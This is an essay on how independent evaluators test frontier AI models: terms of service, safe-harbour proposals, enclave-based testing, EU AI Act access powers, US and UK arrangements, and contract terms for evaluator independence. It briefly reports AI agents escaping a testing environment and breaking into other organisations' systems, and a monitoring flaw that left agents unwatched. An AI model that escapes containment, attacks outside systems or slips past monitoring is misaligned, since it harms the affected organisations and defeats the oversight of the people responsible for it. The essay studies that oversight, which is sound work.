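Anthropic's rule on outputs applies to any AI model, so it can restrict evaluators even though few of them want to build a rival chatbot. A university group that used Claude's answers to train a small program for detecting deception would need permission. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service", according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

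Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has a vaguer clause, which forbids conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover an accurate report that embarrasses the company. Anthropic probably had abuse in mind, but the clause makes no exception for honest criticism.

Testers can apply to the developer for adjusted safeguards or free credits, but both require its approval and give testers much less than an embedded evaluator gets. Approved users can get adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Both companies give researchers free credits, but Adan and colleagues found that researchers have to reapply for them and that neither company had published its rules on what recipients may publish.

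### The safe harbour proposals

Longpre and colleagues wrote their 2024 proposal after some of them had run into these rules themselves. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. In the case they describe most fully, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, explanation or refund. The cost quickly reached hundreds of dollars.

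The researchers also compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into other users' accounts, but these promises seldom covered someone who got a model to produce hate speech or instructions for a weapon. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

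The proposal asks companies for two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Researchers must avoid harming users, report what they find promptly, and usually keep the details private for up to 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of such researchers, and restores an account if it has suspended one wrongly.

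To keep criminals from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues would limit the legal promise to people who could later show that they had followed the rules. Checking afterwards works for lawsuits, but an account ban can end a study halfway through. They therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, with each body answerable for misuse under its own access keys. A company unwilling to share the decision about whom to approve could run a transparent appeals process instead. Appeals would be easier for companies to accept, but a researcher could still lose weeks waiting for an answer.

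In April 2025, Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, presented a broader plan drawn up with experts from universities, industry, security and civil society. Someone who finds a flaw, he said, tends to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media before anyone else does. He wanted three changes:

- legal protection for people who report flaws in AI models, like the protection that security researchers often have;
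- a standard report form and a system for sending each report to everyone who can help fix the problem;
- payment for useful reports.

The reporting system matters because one jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and a tester who emails only one of them leaves the others exposed. As a precedent for payment, he noted that Google had paid about $12 million in a year to people who found faults in its software.

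Companies have adopted parts of these plans. OpenAI has the clearest claim to have adopted a safe harbour. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its existing promise to cover "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. Its 2026 terms for individuals still ban bypassing safety measures, so a careful researcher would want OpenAI to confirm in writing that the promise applies. By 2025, according to Longpre, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer bounties for some flaws in their models. Anthropic still requires prior authorization for jailbreaking, whereas a safe harbour would protect researchers who had not asked first.

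### Can a company sue a tester in the United States?

Closing an account is the likelier response, but American law gives companies at least two possible grounds for a lawsuit beyond breach of contract.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows civil suits against people who use a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they were given. A company could argue that a customer who tricks a model past its safeguards has gone beyond their access, although Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis complex. They also note that OpenAI, when it asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright case, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, which suggests that companies may try this argument.

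Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had things like copy protection in mind. A model's safeguards might count as such a measure if they control access to copyrighted software or text, but it is far from clear that an ordinary jailbreak would violate the section.

The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years. In 2023 a petitioner asked for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office, which concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning may reassure testers who fear a DMCA claim, but it doesn't protect them from account bans. The next round is due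 in 2027.

Some of these violations can also be crimes, and a company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so someone testing a model for bias or dangerous advice may not be covered. It also does not prevent private lawsuits. Creating some content, particularly certain images, can be illegal even when it is done to test a safeguard.

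### When the developer can read the test

A tester who uses the developer's API sends every question to the developer's machines. If the company records the questions and they end up in the training data, the next model may have been trained on the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question test without having memorised any answers. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of the questions, it will score about 68%, and neither the evaluator nor the public will know why the score is higher.

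*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this as half of a two-sided problem. A mutual privacy problem exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. The model's internals and training data are typical examples of what the evaluator needs and the owner wants to keep private. The owner, in turn, may want to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within agreed limits, while the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret.

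A developer that knows the test could also deliberately prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

The evidence for deliberate cheating of this kind is thin, but leaks do occur. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. That finding concerns leaks in general, not evaluators' recorded questions. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one because they were worried about exposure.

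A tester's protection depends on the type of account. In its 2025 agreement for API customers, OpenAI promises not to use their content to improve its services without explicit consent, whereas individual ChatGPT users have to opt out. Anthropic also lets consumers opt out, but still trains on conversations that it flags for safety review. Questions about weapons or self-harm are the most likely to be flagged, so this exception affects safety testers more than almost anyone else. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders could verify it.

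When testers keep a test's method secret, the developer can't help to improve it. After METR's early audit of an Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if they then have to rediscover some things. That seems the better choice, since a developer can explain how to get the best from its model without seeing the questions.

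They discuss three possible remedies. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each needs, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography could let one side prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but researchers had so far used this to protect the model, not the test. The third remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts the data it is processing so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

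An early trial of the enclave, in 2024, used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues report a much more realistic one, in which Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the nonprofit AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Both sides check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, to confirm that it is what they agreed to.
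2. Google sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each side approves the code that will run.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. It could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because part of it was proprietary and would have taken too much work to remove. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed the report that confirmed which software was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Many of the paper's authors work at Google, but they state these weaknesses plainly. The developer has to load its model into the enclave, so the method protects only evaluators with whom the developer already cooperates.

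### Testing models that anyone can download

Testers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a model with published weights. They can run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot read the questions, slow down the tests or close an account. They also get white-box access without asking for it. The licence may still impose conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

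METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models for three reports without having to ask for access or wait for a checkpoint, because the companies had published the weights. A critical report would not have stopped METR from testing the next model, as long as the companies kept publishing their weights.

But METR had no answers from these companies to questions like those it asked OpenAI about GPT-5's training. Testers also can't learn anything from published weights about stronger models still inside the company, and can learn little about the filters and monitoring that the developer adds to its own paid service. And if an evaluator finds a serious danger, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, even if it takes down the original file.

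Good results on open models are also weak evidence about closed ones. A researcher who wants to know whether Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol is safe still has to test that model on its developer's terms.

### Who has the means to test

A developer's permission is of little use to a team that cannot pay for computing. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and asked who designed each one and who controlled its computers, money and model access. Only two gave their African teams a high degree of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with about 20 hours on high-end chips, which a foundation paid for. The SAfriSenti team at two South African universities studied the sentiment of tweets using university machines, rented cloud computing and volunteers.

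Both projects show that independent work can be cheap, but their teams trained or adapted their own models, so they did not need a leading developer's permission. The projects that tested commercial chatbots had less secure support. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its team members worked at the company. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. None of the twelve projects documented any access to a model before its release.

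National income explains only part of the difference. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three and ran models each time. Australia ran its own tests in two. Canada is a rich country but, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs in any of them. This does not prove that anyone shut Canada or Kenya out, because the reports may omit some work and either country may have preferred its role.

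The division of work can still affect the results. In the July 2025 exercise, AI models scored many of the answers, and their scores differed from those of human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore supplied the scoring guides. No institute from India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, took part.

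## What access must developers grant by law or by agreement with governments?

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to let it test a model. The British and American governments rely on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 the US government showed that it could keep a model off the market by other means. None of the laws discussed here gives a private evaluator such as METR the right to test a closed model before release.

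The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Who wants access | Can the developer refuse? | What happens if it does | Who may publish the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission or experts it appoints | No, if the AI Act covers the model | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission, normally without business secrets; the experts owe it confidentiality |
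| A private evaluator in the EU | Yes, but developers that sign the Code of Practice must usually appoint some outside evaluator | The Commission may question whether the developer is complying with the Act | Before release, whatever the contract allows; after release, the evaluator, usually within 30 business days |
| The UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No legal penalty | The institute, without sensitive or proprietary details |
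| CAISI and other US agencies | Yes, on paper | No published penalty, but the government has restricted releases in other ways | The government, which told CAISI in June to pause its public reports |
| A private evaluator in California | Yes | Nothing, but a large developer must say how far outsiders were involved | The developer, in summary; the evaluator, if its contract allows |
| A private evaluator in New York | Yes | Nothing; similar disclosure rules are due to start on 1 January 2027 | As in California |

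### How the European Commission can demand access

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter ones for the most powerful of these, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

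The Commission can test a model for two reasons under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may want to check whether a developer is obeying the Act after written answers have proved insufficient, or it may want to investigate a systemic risk. The process has four main steps:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, consults a board of member states. It may also ask the developer about its own tests and safeguards.
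2. The Commission adopts a decision that sets out the access it wants, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.
3. The developer provides the access, and the AI Office or outside experts carry out the tests.
4. If the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.

Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access in September, but under the regulation the developer would have no right to narrow it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, which keeps the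 test questions private.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These rules don't automatically exclude anyone, but they count against the organisations with the most experience of closed models, since METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all had agreements with OpenAI in 2026. The Commission can instead choose members of its own scientific panel, who may be more independent but have less practice. Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

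The experts would still not be free to publish, because they must keep sensitive information confidential and the regulation gives them no right to issue their own report. Once formal proceedings have begun, however, the Commission can make a developer justify each claim of secrecy and provide a description of each redaction that the public can read. If the Commission finds that the information is not confidential, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the developer a week to object and can then overrule the objection. A public authority therefore makes the final decision on what is secret, which the contracts described earlier left to the developer.

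### Which models the AI Act may not reach

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers argue the exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the Act's limits.

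Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, describes the powers more broadly, as covering evaluation before release. Article 92 does not settle the matter, because it refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the lawyers' narrower reading is right, the Commission could demand an employee's level of access to a model on sale in Europe, but would have no access to a stronger, unreleased model that the developer's own staff were using.

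The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with its rules. This exception matters less as newer models replace these older ones.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Most leading developers show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter comes closer than anything else in these jurisdictions to requiring developers to give private evaluators access to their models. Developers that sign it commit to appointing qualified, independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to testing the model themselves.

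The Code allows two exceptions. A developer need not appoint evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through a full assessment. It is also excused if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own conclusions. Developers make the first judgment on whether either exception applies, and they could interpret both too broadly. A company has an incentive to call a modest update "similarly safe", and it could set the required qualifications so high that no evaluator meets them.

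Under the Code, evaluators should get the access they need to do their work, including a version of the model with few safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal calculations. The developer again makes the first decision about what is appropriate, although the AI Office can question it.

The Code goes further for models already on the market. Developers should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, including to the chain of thought, and publish the criteria for choosing them. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not disrupting the service. They also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk. These protections amount to a safe harbour like the one Longpre and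 colleagues proposed, but they cover only evaluators the developer accepts.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, but they must show that they meet its requirements in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

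### Enforcement since August 2026

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its new powers, the power to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and how developers monitor the use of their models. The AI Office is therefore checking whether developers use outside evaluators, even where it has not tested models itself.

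By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the answers are still insufficient, the Commission will have one of the two legal grounds for testing the models itself.

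The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have since urged EU leaders to go beyond requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines. There is no public record that the Commission has ordered access to a model under Article 92.

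Staffing may be one reason, since the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Another may be that a power to fine is most useful as a threat. Before August the Commission could not threaten fines, and it spent months, until June 2026, trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. The new powers will be easier to judge when a developer next refuses access.

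The AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It may want to model its own inspections on such evaluations, or expect them of developers under the Code.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary agreements

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. It depends on promises that began at the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release.

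In April 2024, within six months of the companies' public promise to allow testing before release, Politico reported that most of them had not done so. Google DeepMind had given the institute some early access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. He was partly right, because neither side then had the systems or secure procedures for it. But the only consequence the companies faced for breaking their promise was some bad press.

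The institute's access has since improved greatly. In 2025 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by 2026 it was routinely testing new Claude models before release.

The memoranda are unenforceable statements of intent, so developers still decide how much time the institute gets. When Google withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release, the only visible consequence was an open letter from parliamentarians.

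In its 2024 *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute said it was not a regulator and would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Its first published results, in May 2024, did not name the five models it had tested. Later reports have named models, including o1, but much of what the public learns about the institute's tests still comes from short summaries in developers' system cards. The British government can therefore know about a problem with a model without British users being told.

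### The United States before June 2026

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI used to publish reports on some of the models it tested.

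In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. That month, the administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials worked on the framework, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

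### Two withdrawn models and a secret framework

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, days after the order appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

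Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

Critics with very different politics concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. They include the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also calls the scheme a licensing system in practice.

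Their evidence shows that the government can stop or narrow a release, but not that a developer would suffer for refusing a test. The government has not publicly said that Anthropic refused one, and the framework did not yet exist. Still, a developer's lawyers would probably advise against refusing the department that had just taken two competing products off the market.

In early August the White House described the finished framework to a handful of companies but did not publish it. What is known comes mostly from people who attended:

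- It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define state-of-the-art. It excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August.
- The government tests models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, then shares the models with federal agencies and "trusted corporate partners", as described in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026).
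- Nobody outside knows who these partners are or whether foreign governments can qualify, as noted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- It has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models they have not yet released. This comes from another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, which adds that even the companies involved were largely working from memory.

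The Semafor article *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* cites people in the industry who said that companies that were not at the briefing might stay out of the scheme simply because they knew too little about it. No publicly known part of the framework offers anything to nonprofit evaluators.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies for details of how the framework works, who takes part and what legal authority it rests on, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was still refusing to release this information. In the most recent federal step, the six companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for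 finishing an audit, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but do not require them to use any.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against those risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved.

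A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part. It could not claim an outside test that never happened, because the law bans false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe and justify what it removes. The law does not set the terms of an evaluator's contract, so a developer could truthfully report that METR tested a model without disclosing how long METR had or whether the developer could block its report.

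In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year. An early version of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on published frameworks and outside assessment are similar to those in SB 53, and it also does not require an external evaluation.

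Disclosure can still put pressure on developers. If four developers report outside tests of their new models and a fifth reports none, the fifth's customers and insurers can ask why. Disclosure puts much less pressure on developers to improve the quality of an evaluation, because three days with an early checkpoint and three weeks with the final model both count as outside involvement.

### Are government evaluators more independent?

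Government evaluators are clearly more independent financially than private ones. The Commission, the UK institute and CAISI are publicly funded, so no developer can end their work by declining to renew a contract, and they do not need free tokens or donations from people in the industry.

The government bodies differ much more in how well they are protected from losing access. The UK institute is in roughly the same position as METR, relying on developers' goodwill. Its position is stronger in practice, because a company would probably hesitate to shut out a government that can pass laws and buys software, but the delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that it is not very strong. The Commission does not need goodwill where the Act applies. In the United States, developers may now depend more on the government than it does on them, since they need the goodwill of a department that both tests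 models and controls their export.

That creates a problem private evaluators do not have, because a government can use a safety test to favour one company or punish another. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the executive order continues a style of government based on broad executive discretion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that secrecy leaves outsiders free to suspect cronyism whether the White House approves a model or judges one unsafe, as with Fable and Mythos. There is no public proof of favouritism in either direction. But there is also no published standard to cite if a company believes its model was treated unfairly, or if a member of the public thinks a dangerous model passed too easily.

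The Commission faces a different kind of political pressure because it is seeking a global agreement on AI that would need American support while its inspectors investigate American companies. Its procedures offer some protection, because it must give reasons for demanding access and hear the developer before imposing a fine.

The greatest weakness of government evaluators is secrecy. Officials have good reason, as Cato accepts, to hide test questions that would help an attacker. But CAISI's pause covered its public reports in general. METR could at least publish its view that Anthropic had not supported a safety claim, and tell readers when a company had removed evidence. CAISI's staff may have found something just as important since June, but they would need the administration's permission to say so.

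## Which contract terms and ways of paying would make evaluators more independent?

A developer could adopt better contract terms immediately. Having a third party choose and pay evaluators would take longer, because it requires a fund, someone to run it and probably a law. But it would also stop evaluators from depending on the developer for future work. Contract terms mostly can't do this, because even a contract that protects an evaluator during an assessment doesn't oblige the developer to invite the evaluator back.

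### Access, notes and the power to end an assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest discussion of contract terms. It warns that a developer could promise access in general terms and then restrict it once the work is under way. To prevent this, it proposes a contract that gives evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work. Evaluators could also request anything else they needed, and the developer would have to either agree or give them a specific reason for refusing.

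This term matters most when evaluators find something unexpected or learn that the evidence is incomplete. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then agreed to two more visits so that they could clear up questions and fix limitations in early versions of their report, and the work took six days in all. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing, but it could have refused without explaining why. The proposed term would make refusing harder, though it would also require the developer to arrange security for requests it couldn't predict.

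Developers can also influence an assessment through the evaluators' notes. If the company's lawyers read every note before it leaves the building, the company learns what the evaluators suspect but haven't yet confirmed. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers need some protection, such as a ban on taking copies away, but warn that too much control over notes and records would make the assessment less independent. One option they list is escrow, in which a third party holds the notes. This seems better than review by the company's lawyers, because neither side could alter or delete the notes during a dispute.

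The paper is less helpful on when a developer may cut off access, which it treats mainly as a security measure, alongside activity logs and two-factor login. A developer needs to be able to lock a stolen account within minutes, but it could use the same power to end an assessment that was going badly for the company. A contract could let the developer immediately suspend one person's account for a listed security reason, provided it explained the decision in writing and let the evaluator's organisation send a replacement. The contract could also let the evaluator publish what it had found if the developer ended the whole assessment.

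Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This would prevent a silent exit, but readers would not learn what the assessment found. They oppose letting developers block findings and recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter.

A long contract could do more than any of these terms to reduce evaluators' fear of losing access. The developer would decide on renewal every few years instead of with every model, so one harsh report would put less at risk. Charnock and colleagues also favour continuous assessment, mainly because companies' models and safeguards change so quickly. However, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may grow too fond of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues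 who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation adds work, since each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

A contract could also address evaluators' hopes of a job at the developer. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised, and Charnock and colleagues propose a similar cooling-off period for AI evaluators. This would make recruitment harder, and a fund that paid evaluators during the waiting period would help but add to the cost.

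Finally, a contract can require the developer to respond to what evaluators find. During METR's first project inside Anthropic, the company fixed a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored in less than 24 hours. But METR's report describes no procedure for cases where Anthropic declines to fix a problem. Under the paper's proposal, a named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. The company would also publish which recommendations it rejected and why. As the system matured, the worst unresolved cases would also go to a government body, but developers are unlikely to accept this while assessments remain voluntary.

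### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published AEF-1, its standard and checklist for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 requires evaluators to be free of organisational or financial control by the developer and to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

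The forum followed this with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in September. It sets five conditions for embedded evaluators:

- They are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and take no reward that depends on their findings.
- Companies use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
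- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process.
- They have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- They get the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

When the letter appeared, more than 100 people had signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They did not sign AEF-1 itself, which the letter cites as an example of suitable terms. The letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. The letter does not specify who would provide the secure funding.

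Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they did so last month or are discussing a job. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No". METR does seem to have told its readers about the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's report. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

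AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

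The forum should close both loopholes by adding a few questions to its checklist. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding, but conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can rarely show that. He also objects, rightly, that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations, though no disclosure rule could do that.

### A publication clause and an awkward finding

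Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers redact anything security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo's terms at OpenAI make a similar distinction, which is hard to enforce when evidence is both damaging and confidential. The AI Evaluator Forum's narrower wording would protect only "critical interests" in matters such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

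Both versions still leave room for arguments about the developer's motives. A better clause would specify which parts of a report the developer can never remove, whatever its reason. In plain words, it could read:

1. The evaluator writes the report and decides what it concludes.
2. The developer receives a draft 15 business days before publication. It may point out errors and ask the evaluator to remove details that would reveal a trade secret, help an attacker, or expose a customer or private person.
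3. For each detail, the developer gives its reason and suggests wording that hides the detail but keeps the meaning.
4. The developer may not remove a conclusion about risk, the evaluator's degree of confidence, a statement of what the evaluator could not see, or the fact that something is missing.
5. If the two sides disagree about a detail, a neutral expert whom they chose before the work began decides within five business days.
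6. If the report describes a dangerous flaw that the developer is still fixing, the evaluator waits up to 30 more business days.
7. These rules still apply if either side ends the assessment early.

Suppose a company has told the public that it monitors "almost all" of the work done by its internal AI agents, but an evaluator finds that it has failed to monitor 30% because its monitoring system recognises only agents that staff start with one particular tool. The example is invented, but METR found a somewhat similar flaw at Anthropic. Changing a single setting made Anthropic's system mislabel an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor it.

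The company first objects that the report names a secret tool, so the evaluator writes "an internal tool" instead. It then argues that an attacker could exploit the gap, and the evaluator waits while engineers close it. The company also wants the 30% figure removed because rivals could use it to infer how its staff divide their work between tools. The neutral expert agrees, and the evaluator changes the figure to "a substantial share".

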